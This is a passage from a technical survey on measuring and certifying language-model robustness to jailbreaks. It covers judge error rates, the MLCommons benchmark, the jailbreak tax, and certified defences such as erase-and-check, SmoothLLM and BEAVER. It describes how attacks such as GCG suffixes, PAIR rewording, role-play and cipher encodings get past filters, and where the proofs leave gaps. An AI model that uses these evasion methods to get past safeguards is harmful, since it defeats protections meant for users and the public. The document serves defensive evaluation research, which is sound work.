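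The judge would flag 1.0% of the replies from a perfectly safe system, so a developer who eliminated the harm would see the flagged share fall only from 1.09% to 1.00% and could easily mistake the change for noise. A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity but not its false-positive rate can conclude only that at most 1.2% of replies are harmful (1.089% divided by 0.9). The judge's raw output therefore can't support a claim that the rate is well below 1%.

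Rearranging the formula gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

θ = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is the correct 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, *f*. If the tester believed that *f* was 0.9%, the formula would estimate from the same flags that 0.21% of replies were harmful. At 1.1% it gives a negative share. Researchers may then report zero, a rule that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies in a study of reviews of scientific papers.

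To learn *f*, people have to label harmless replies and see how many the judge flags. When harm is rare and the judge has scored an unlimited number of replies, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give leads to a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √( *f*(1 − *f*) / *m* ) / (*s* − *f*),

where *m* is the number of harmless replies that people have labelled. With 1,000 labels, the margin is ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the quantity that the tester wants to measure. Reducing it to ±0.1 points takes about 48,000 labels. Weaker judges need more, because the divisor shrinks as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds a warning from epidemiology that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one.

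Having people check the flagged replies takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 replies, confirm that 90 are harmful, and divide by the judge's sensitivity to get the total of 100. This removes the false alarms, but the tester still needs to know what fraction of harmful replies the judge misses. Only ten of the 98,911 unflagged replies are harmful, so a tester looking for them would have to read nearly 10,000 replies, on average, to find one.

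A judge can miss many successful jailbreaks. When FAR.AI compared the judge behind its *AI Security Leaderboard* with 600 human labels, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks, but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. At these error rates, a technique that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 62%. A developer could then pass a test for universal jailbreaks because the judge missed some of the successes.

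In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from attacked models, all of which StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so those accuracies do not apply to a whole benchmark. Still, they show that a judge's agreement with people on easy replies is poor evidence of its accuracy on hard ones.

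False alarms most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that generate many replies. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a best-of-N attack, which varies a request up to 10,000 times and keeps whatever works. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of flags that people confirmed.

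### The MLCommons benchmark

The largest attempt to standardise such tests comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests minus the share of safe replies to the same requests under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the measure with version 0.5 of the benchmark. The average gap across the 39 text systems tested was 19.81 percentage points.

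Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the first complete run of the method in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories. Each system received every request plainly and then in disguised forms. They implemented twelve known types of attack, all single messages, but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it.

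Across all the systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The categories varied widely:

| Category | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
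| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The systems refused almost all plain requests about violent crime, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome there than in any other category. But the baseline figure for each category is based on only 192 replies (24 requests to each of eight systems), so 1.56% is three replies.

Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while those that encoded or slightly altered the text did so less than 15% of the time. For the three smaller systems, with at most 31 billion parameters, the share of replies the judge flagged was on average about 21 percentage points higher under attack than without one. For three of the five larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the share was lower under attack.

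A negative gap could mean that the system recognised the attack and refused, which would be good news. It could also mean that the system didn't understand the disguised request, or that it answered in a code the judge didn't read correctly. Maple and colleagues write that their results can't distinguish these explanations. A system may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests.

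The judge's errors make all of these figures uncertain. On human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe replies at that rate throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged nearly 38% of the replies from a perfectly safe system, yet it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Correcting for the published error rates gives an impossible unsafe share of −42%. Those rates therefore cannot hold across the benchmark, so they cannot give the true share of unsafe replies. The mismatch probably arose because the labelled sample contained a larger share of difficult replies. That sample came from only 15 requests, and one person labelled most of it.

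A difference between two measurements can survive some errors that would ruin either one alone. If *s* and *f* are the same with and without the attack, the false alarms cancel:

measured gap = (*s* − *f*) × true gap.

The measured gap would then have the right sign but be too small. But the two rates may well differ, since Maple and colleagues say replies to attacks are harder to judge. In the extreme case, if all eight systems were perfectly safe, a judge that wrongly flagged 11.08% of their replies to plain requests and 18.65% of their replies to attacks would still produce the benchmark's overall result. That is very unlikely to have happened, but false flags could account for part of the measured gap. The judge could also miss harmful replies to attacks, which could make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

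Testers can check for this by having people label replies from each condition. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use pictures, did so with 250 replies from four conditions. Switching to human labels would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, but the effects were large enough that the order of the conditions would have stayed the same. MLCommons' overall gap is about as large as the largest of these shifts.

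Even with a perfect judge, the Resilience Gap would measure how much a set of attacks changes a system's behaviour, not how safe the system is. Suppose one system's unsafe replies rise from 1% to 10% under attack and another's rise from 30% to 32%. The second has the smaller gap, but under attack it gives unsafe replies more than three times as often. A system that complied with every harmful request when not under attack could not have a positive gap.

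The gap is also an average over a fixed list of attacks, so it does not measure the worst case. It cannot show progress between releases either. The fall from 19.81 to 7.57 coincided with changes to the systems, requests, attacks and judge, and Maple and colleagues caution against reading it as an improvement in safety.

### Partial and incompetent answers

Many replies fall between refusal and compliance. A model may condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it, or agree to help and provide nothing useful. MLCommons scores each reply from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", the extent to which it treats the behaviour as acceptable, and separately on "enablement", the extent to which it helps someone carry it out. In most categories a 2 on either makes the reply unsafe, so an enthusiastic but useless answer can count as a violation. Nine people who labelled the same 40 replies agreed more on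 whether a reply was unsafe (reliability score 0.88) than on its legitimization (0.54) or enablement (0.63).

The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale of five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance, the middle level, as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply and ignored whether the instructions it gave would work. This is a sensible way to study refusals, but it would be a poor way to estimate danger, because a model can comply and get the answer wrong.

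To find out how often that happens, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed questions with known answers. They took harmless questions in mathematics and biology, made models refuse to answer them, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

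Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that the jailbroken model had answered. One attack, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. A judge that checked only for compliance would have counted all of the jailbroken model's answers as successes. The relative drop was about as large for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama as for smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that more capable models do not lose less accuracy.

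Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and compared five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because many of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not.

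The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. The heaviest losses that Nikolić and colleagues found came from attacks that use a language model to reword the request, which may damage the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, which keep the question intact. They also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The models differed too. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes of one generation of Llama, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared Claude models that differed in generation and in how long they could reason. Losses from having to decode the request should shrink as models improve, but losses from a damaged question may not.

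For a robustness claim, the average loss of capability across jailbreaks matters less than the smallest, because an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks cause almost no loss, including one that simply shows the model many examples of compliance. Zhu and colleagues also found a small loss with an automated attack, which reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. The attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

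Their evidence covers only one family of models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past current classifiers. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, so the results may not transfer to the long practical projects that worry developers most. In a preliminary test on a task that required many steps of action, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

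## Do certificates for images carry over to prompts?

A certificate for an image classifier covers every picture within a small distance of the original. To prove something similar about text, researchers first have to choose which changes the proof should cover. They began with text classifiers because the rest of the problem is the same as for images. A text classifier takes a passage and assigns it a label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

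### Swapping words for synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word in a review with a similar word from a fixed list, so "films" might become "movies" and "made" might become "delivered". The median review in the paper's collection has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test one by one.

The classifier turns each word into a row of numbers, called a word vector, and similar words usually have similar vectors. For each position in the review, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. It then uses interval bound propagation to follow these ranges through the network, as it would for an image. If every point in the boxes leads to the right label, no combination of synonyms can change that label. The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond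 to any word, so the verifier sometimes fails to certify a safe review. Jia and colleagues reduced these failures by training the classifier and its word vectors together to keep the bounds tight.

When Jia and colleagues attacked the resulting classifiers with well-chosen synonyms, accuracy on the reviews was 75%, compared with 8% for classifiers trained in the ordinary way and 35% for those trained on extra examples with words swapped. Separately from the attacks, they proved robustness for a large fraction of the test reviews.

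The proof covers every combination of words on the lists. It assumes that these swaps preserve meaning, which is usually true but depends on how the lists were compiled. One swap in the paper changes "best" to "better", which might make the review seem less enthusiastic.

### Following the arithmetic through a transformer

None of those classifiers was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying one. The main difficulty is a step called attention, which computes how much each token should draw on every other token by multiplying numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. The attacker's words can affect both factors, whereas a layer in a simpler network multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights.

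Suppose the two factors are 1 + *t* and 1 − *t*, where *t* depends on the attacker's choice of word and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − *t*², which lies between 0.99 and 1. A verifier that keeps only the range of each factor has to allow for both being 0.9 or both being 1.1, so its range for the product is 0.81 to 1.21, which is forty times as wide as the true range.

Shi and colleagues bound the product above and below with flat planes, which keep some of the connection between the two factors. Here the planes give a range of 0.99 to 1.03. A second pair of planes, tilted the other way, does equally well in this example and better or worse in other cases. Liu, Zhang and Zhao blend the two pairs in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), using an optimiser to choose the mixture for each product. An equal mixture gives 0.99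 to 1.01, which is still twice as wide as the true range.

A transformer computes many such products in each layer, and each layer's output ranges feed into the next, so the slack accumulates with depth. Attention also uses softmax, a function that turns scores into shares that add up to one, and the verifier has to bound that too. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) proposes bounds for this step and tests them on small networks. Longer passages are harder to verify because every position draws on every other. A passage of 100 tokens has 10,000 pairs and one of 1,000 tokens has a million, and changing a single word can affect the results at every position.

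Liu and colleagues tested their method on classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The new bounds certified about the same distances as the method of Shi and colleagues with one layer, and distances up to 3.6 times as large with six, which suggests how much precision the older bounds lost as layers were added. Each certificate still covers changes to only one word, measured as a distance between word vectors, in a classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

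Llama 3 8B, a small chat model by current standards, has 32 layers and generates its reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a verifier would have to follow a branching tree of possible replies. Those replies have no correct label, so the proof would in practice also have to include an automated judge, which makes errors.

Gross and colleagues tried another white-box approach in 2024. They worked out how very small transformers find the largest number in a short list, and used that explanation to write shorter proofs that bound how often the transformers answer correctly. A more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. But small errors compounded across the parts they could not explain, much as slack does in bound propagation. Their proofs also concerned average accuracy, not the worst case.

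### Checking every shortened prompt

Most certificates for chat models avoid the arithmetic inside the model altogether. Researchers build a procedure around the model and prove something about the procedure. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues start with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker might fool this filter by adding tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Their defence, erase-and-check, deals with additions of up to 20 tokens in three steps:

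1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last 20.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

Suppose a school's filter flags "Write my essay on Macbeth", but a pupil finds seven gibberish tokens that make the filter accept the request when added to the end. On its eighth check, erase-and-check deletes exactly those seven tokens, so the filter receives the original request and flags it. The pupil cannot prevent this, whatever the seven tokens are and however long it took to find them.

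If the filter flags a prompt, erase-and-check blocks the same prompt with any ending of up to 20 tokens. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which the tester can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of them. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 requests that they had set aside for testing after using the other 400 to develop it.

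Those percentages are measurements on a limited sample of requests. A filter that missed 2.5% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of catching 120 out of 120. The requests also all came from one collection, and a customer's harmful requests may be different.

Erase-and-check does better than a direct copy of the image method would. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote among altered copies, and Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over erase-and-check's shortened prompts could certify endings of at most 10 tokens. Their own rule instead treats a prompt as harmful if any one of the shortened versions is flagged. They can use this rule because an attacker who wants forbidden text has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

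However, each extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of shortened prompts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts. The actual figures were about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For one unbroken block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the procedure has to try deleting every such block, which takes 1,811 checks. If the attacker may scatter up to five tokens anywhere in the prompt, it has to try every set of up to five:

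1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 ≈ 79 million.

Kumar and colleagues tried the scattered version on harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens. Allowing for six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for the filter alone. They know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens this way, so the extra time would protect against a hypothetical attack.

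### Voting over damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) kept the majority vote. Its authors had noticed that the attack strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) are brittle. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to put at the end of a request. It succeeded 98% of the time on the chat model Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2, but some kinds of random change to 10% of the string's characters reduced both rates to below 1%.

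SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, usually no more than 20, and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

Smoothing for images works with any classifier, but SmoothLLM's guarantee requires an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a string "*k*-unstable" if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. Given that, they can calculate the probability α that random changes disable the attack in a single copy. With *N* copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

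Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. But a vote amplifies whatever usually happens to a single copy. If α is 0.4, ten copies succeed only 37% of the time, and if it is 0.1, they succeed 0.2% of the time. For an attack that survives most typing errors, voting is worse than answering one damaged copy.

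Robey and colleagues prove the formula by assuming *k*-instability, which they call "simplifying" and support with their measurements of GCG. The assumption has no such support for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the success rate of the attacks fell smoothly and did not drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

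success rate ≈ 0.292 *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

which never goes below 1.3%. They replace the old assumption with a weaker one: after at least *k* changes, the attack still works with probability at most ε. An operator who will accept ε = 5% can read *k* = 6 off the curve and work out how many copies are needed for a chosen success rate. In their example, ten copies are typically enough for 95%.

This is more realistic, but ε now comes from an experiment on two models with seven billion parameters each, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The step from the curve to the guarantee has a further problem, because the new assumption is about a single string, while the measured success rate is an average over many. Suppose that average is 5%. If every string still works after 5% of the random changes, a majority vote over ten sufficiently altered copies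 will fail to stop it about three times in a million. But if one string in twenty still works after all the changes and the rest work after none, the vote fails for 5% of strings however many copies are used, and an attacker would look for those strings and reuse them.

### Hiding most of the prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about brittle strings. Its system hides a random selection of the user's tokens and has the model decide from the rest whether to refuse. It repeats this many times and takes the majority decision. It never hides the developer's instructions and formatting, since the attacker cannot change them.

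If the attacker has replaced *r* of the user's *n* tokens, and the system keeps *k* of them, the chance that it keeps none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

In those cases the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its decision cannot change. In the other cases the proof has to assume the worst, that every vote goes the attacker's way. The attacker can therefore take away at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. If a share *p* of the votes was for refusal before the attack, refusal is certain to keep its majority when

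*p* − (1 − ρ) > ½.

Here is what this requires when the attacker has replaced 5 tokens out of 100:

| Tokens kept | Samples with a replaced token | Share of votes needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | more than 73% |
| 10 | 42% | more than 92% |
| 12 | 48% | more than 98% |
| 20 | 68% | impossible |

With 20 tokens kept, even a unanimous vote for refusal could fall to 32%. With five kept, it would remain a comfortable majority, but the model would have to recognise a harmful 100-word request from five random words, which could easily be "the", "please", "of", "a" and "kitchen".

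Cheng and colleagues trained the model to handle text with hidden tokens and measured how hiding tokens affects its general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing would score about 25%, the model scored 68.3% with nine in ten tokens visible, 65.8% with half visible and 34.2% with one in ten visible.

They recommend keeping 70% of the tokens and report that this certifies robustness to an average of 14.6 changed tokens under GCG. Their proof does not support that figure. It ends by requiring the lead of refusal over compliance to exceed 2(1 − ρ), the same condition as above, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is easier to meet. When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the samples, so no majority is large enough to certify robustness to it. Under the correct condition, a system that keeps half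 or more of the tokens cannot certify even one replacement. A system that keeps a tenth can certify at most six, but the paper lists a median of 28.

The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones. Cheng and colleagues include additions and deletions in their threat model, and GCG works by adding tokens. The reported fall in GCG's success rate on Llama 3, from 84.2% to 1.2%, does not depend on the proof, but it was measured against a particular attack and does not guarantee robustness.

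### Damaging the prompt and repairing it

A model may misread a prompt full of random errors, so other defences reword the prompt while trying to preserve its meaning. SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), takes a vote over the model's replies to reworded versions of the prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its defence damages random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, repairs the copy by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, translating or summarising, and takes a majority vote over the model's replies.

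The guarantee in the title is about the vote. Let α be the probability that the model refuses a single damaged and repaired copy. Lin and colleagues prove that the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2*N* ).

For 95% confidence with ten copies, the bound requires the model to refuse at least 89% of single copies. With 100 copies, it requires only 62%. The bound is cautious, since a direct calculation for ten copies puts the requirement at about 70%.

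The theorem does not show that α is that high for any particular prompt. To connect α with the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals start at zero and rise by at least a fixed amount *L* for each unit of damage. They call *L* a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change, as it does in the image certificates, and does not guarantee any change. A prompt that does not depend on exact wording could still succeed after any amount of damage that leaves its meaning readable, and the assumption is false for such a prompt.

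### A paraphrase and a role-play request

The pupil does not need gibberish to get an essay from the assistant. The pupil can reword "Write my essay on Macbeth" as "Compose five paragraphs about Macbeth that I could hand in tomorrow", or ask the assistant to play a prize-winning student who reads the finished essay aloud. Both changes are ordinary, and the certificates offer little protection against either.

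A synonym certificate covers single-word swaps in a text of fixed length, so it doesn't cover the paraphrase, which changes the length and word order. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee for the paraphrase either, because deleting tokens from it never produces the original request. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. Erase-and-check can cover a role-play request if the pupil quotes the original words exactly and the text around them is short enough, but the pupil can avoid the guarantee by writing a longer scene or rewording the request.

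SmoothLLM's certificate does not help because a few wrong letters do not hide what the pupil wants, so the request is not *k*-unstable for any useful *k*. Random ablation fails because the paraphrase replaces almost every token, so almost every sample contains a replaced one. The disrupt-and-rectify theorem applies to both requests, but only once the model's refusal rate on them is known, and that rate is what the developer wanted a guarantee about.

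In principle, a certificate could cover all paraphrases of a request, but someone would first have to define precisely which texts count as paraphrases. Proofs that limit the model's output whatever the input avoid this problem but have other difficulties.

Robustness outside the certified set can only be measured. Lin and colleagues tested several defences on the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. They also included a perplexity filter, which has no certificate and blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as gibberish. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions, and the other figures are attack success rates.

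| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adapted to the defence | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | n/a | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 98% | 37.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

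The GCG column overstates the defences' strength, because the researchers prepared those attacks against the undefended model. Even so, 8.6% of them succeeded against SmoothLLM, whose inventors, Robey and colleagues, had reported less than 1%. Robey and colleagues had also tried an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger. They could not run it on SmoothLLM directly, because the defence has no usable gradient, so they attacked a smooth substitute and transferred the resulting attacks to SmoothLLM. Experience with image defences is a reason to treat such a result with caution.

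Erase-and-check stopped most of the PAIR attacks, although its proof does not cover them, because its filter correctly classified many of the rewritten requests as harmful. The system also followed only half as many harmless instructions as the undefended model, so some of its apparent robustness probably came from blocking too much.

Disrupt-and-rectify reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 20% with little loss of usefulness. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, it succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5-turbo. An attacker with a list of forbidden requests would therefore get answers to roughly one in five or six of them, despite the "guaranteed" defence. Both models are several generations old, and the trade-off between usefulness and robustness may be different on current models.

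### What a narrow guarantee is worth

One defence of these methods is that they were never claimed to stop every attack. Kumar and colleagues note that automated attacks like GCG can produce an endless supply of adversarial strings, and that a single string can work on many requests and several models. Strings of 20 tokens had reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5. Erase-and-check blocks all such strings up to a set length, for any request that its filter recognises as harmful. This guarantee holds whatever algorithm produced the string, so a better search algorithm would not defeat it.

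The perplexity filter, which comes with no proof, also stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna and barely reduced the model's usefulness. But Kumar and colleagues note that later attacks get past such filters with strings that read like natural text. Erase-and-check would catch a fluent 20-token string as surely as a meaningless one. For attacks within its limits, the proof ends the cycle in which each new defence works only until somebody designs an attack against it.

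Robey and colleagues make a different argument, based on how much computation attack and defense require. With its default settings, GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, while SmoothLLM uses at most 20 or so to resist it. In image classification, the defender usually does most of the computation, because it has to retrain the network or run it thousands of times, but here the attacker does most of it.

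Both replies are fair, but their value depends on what else the attacker can do. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" introduces PAIR, which is as automatic as GCG. Blocking an attack that takes 256,000 queries does little to deter someone who can switch to one that takes twenty. A narrow certificate is more useful in a system that already has another way to stop rewordings that take few queries, because an attacker might then have to go back to searching for strings.

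## Can the probability of a harmful output be bounded by proof?

Nobody has defined the set of phrasings that a certificate for prompts should cover, so other researchers try to prove something about the output instead. A model samples its tokens at random, so one prompt can lead to many replies, each with a definite probability. The chance that the next reply to that prompt will be harmful is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful replies. In some cases researchers can prove that this chance lies between two limits.

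### The tree of possible replies

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree that starts from the empty reply. Each branch adds one token and has the probability that the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that a reply starts with those tokens. If a model starts its reply with "Try" 60% of the time, and follows that with "again" 70% of the time, then 42% of its replies (0.6 × 0.7) start with "Try again".

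With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible replies of 32 tokens, so nobody can search the whole tree of replies. But most replies have almost no probability, and the probabilities of a branch's continuations always add up to the probability of the branch itself. We can therefore explore a small part of the tree and still know exactly how much probability the rest contains.

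Ordinary tests cover little of this tree. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small model that plans manufacturing steps and had scored 100% on its test set. By following the model's token probabilities, they could measure how much probability it still gave to outputs that can appear when it samples tokens at random but never when it always picks the most likely one.

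### Searching the likeliest branches first

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that searches the tree for one prompt at a time. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add these continuations to the tree. If the reply is finished, ask the judge whether it is harmful.
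3. Update the limits. The probability of harm is at least the total for replies judged harmful, and at most 1 minus the total for replies judged harmless.

The search ends when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out. The limits are valid whenever the search stops.

Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring assistant "What is 7 × 8?" The assistant may give hints but not answers, so the judge flags any reply that contains "56". To keep the tree small, every reply is two words long and the tolerance is 0.10.

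| Step | Branch | Action | Harm at least | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty reply (1.00) | Run the model: "Try" 0.60, "It's" 0.30, "Um" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Try" (0.60) | Run the model: "Try again" 0.42, "Try counting" 0.12, "Try 56" 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Try again" (0.42) | Judge: harmless | 0 | 0.58 |
| 4 | "It's" (0.30) | Run the model: "It's 56" 0.24, "It's even" 0.06 | 0 | 0.58 |
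| 5 | "It's 56" (0.24) | Judge: harmful | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 6 | "Try counting" (0.12) | Judge: harmless | 0.24 | 0.46 |

After three runs of the model, the search has proved that the assistant gives the answer away between 24% and 46% of the time. The 22-point gap comes from "Um", "Try 56" and "It's even", which the search left unresolved. These bounds show that the assistant fails too often for a school that tolerates a 10% failure rate, but they don't settle whether it is acceptable to a school that tolerates 30%.

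A branch's probability never rises as tokens are added, so any search that reaches the tolerance has to expand every unfinished branch whose probability is above it. BEAVER expands only those branches, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per run can finish in fewer runs. To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step. It counts the discarded probability as unresolved, so the limits remain valid for the full model. An earlier method, from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), also followed only the most likely tokens, but its results describe a model restricted to those tokens.

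### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, coding and toxicity tasks. The privacy judge checks for any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron archive, the coding judge checks for insecure patterns in C and C++ code, and the toxicity judge is a classifier that scores offensive language. Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial context, assembled at random from a bank of role descriptions and sentences that press the model to comply.

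They called a prompt risky if the search proved that more than 10% of replies would be harmful, safe if it proved that at most 10% would be, and open if it proved neither. The table gives the number of prompts in each category, out of 300.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
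| Qwen2.5 14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The comparison method samples whole replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as this sampler did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code it certified 1.2 times as many, and on privacy the two methods certified the same number. A toxic reply can take many forms, each with a tiny probability, so the sampler adds up their total slowly. In the privacy task, a few likely addresses account for most of the probability, so the sampler finds most of it quickly.

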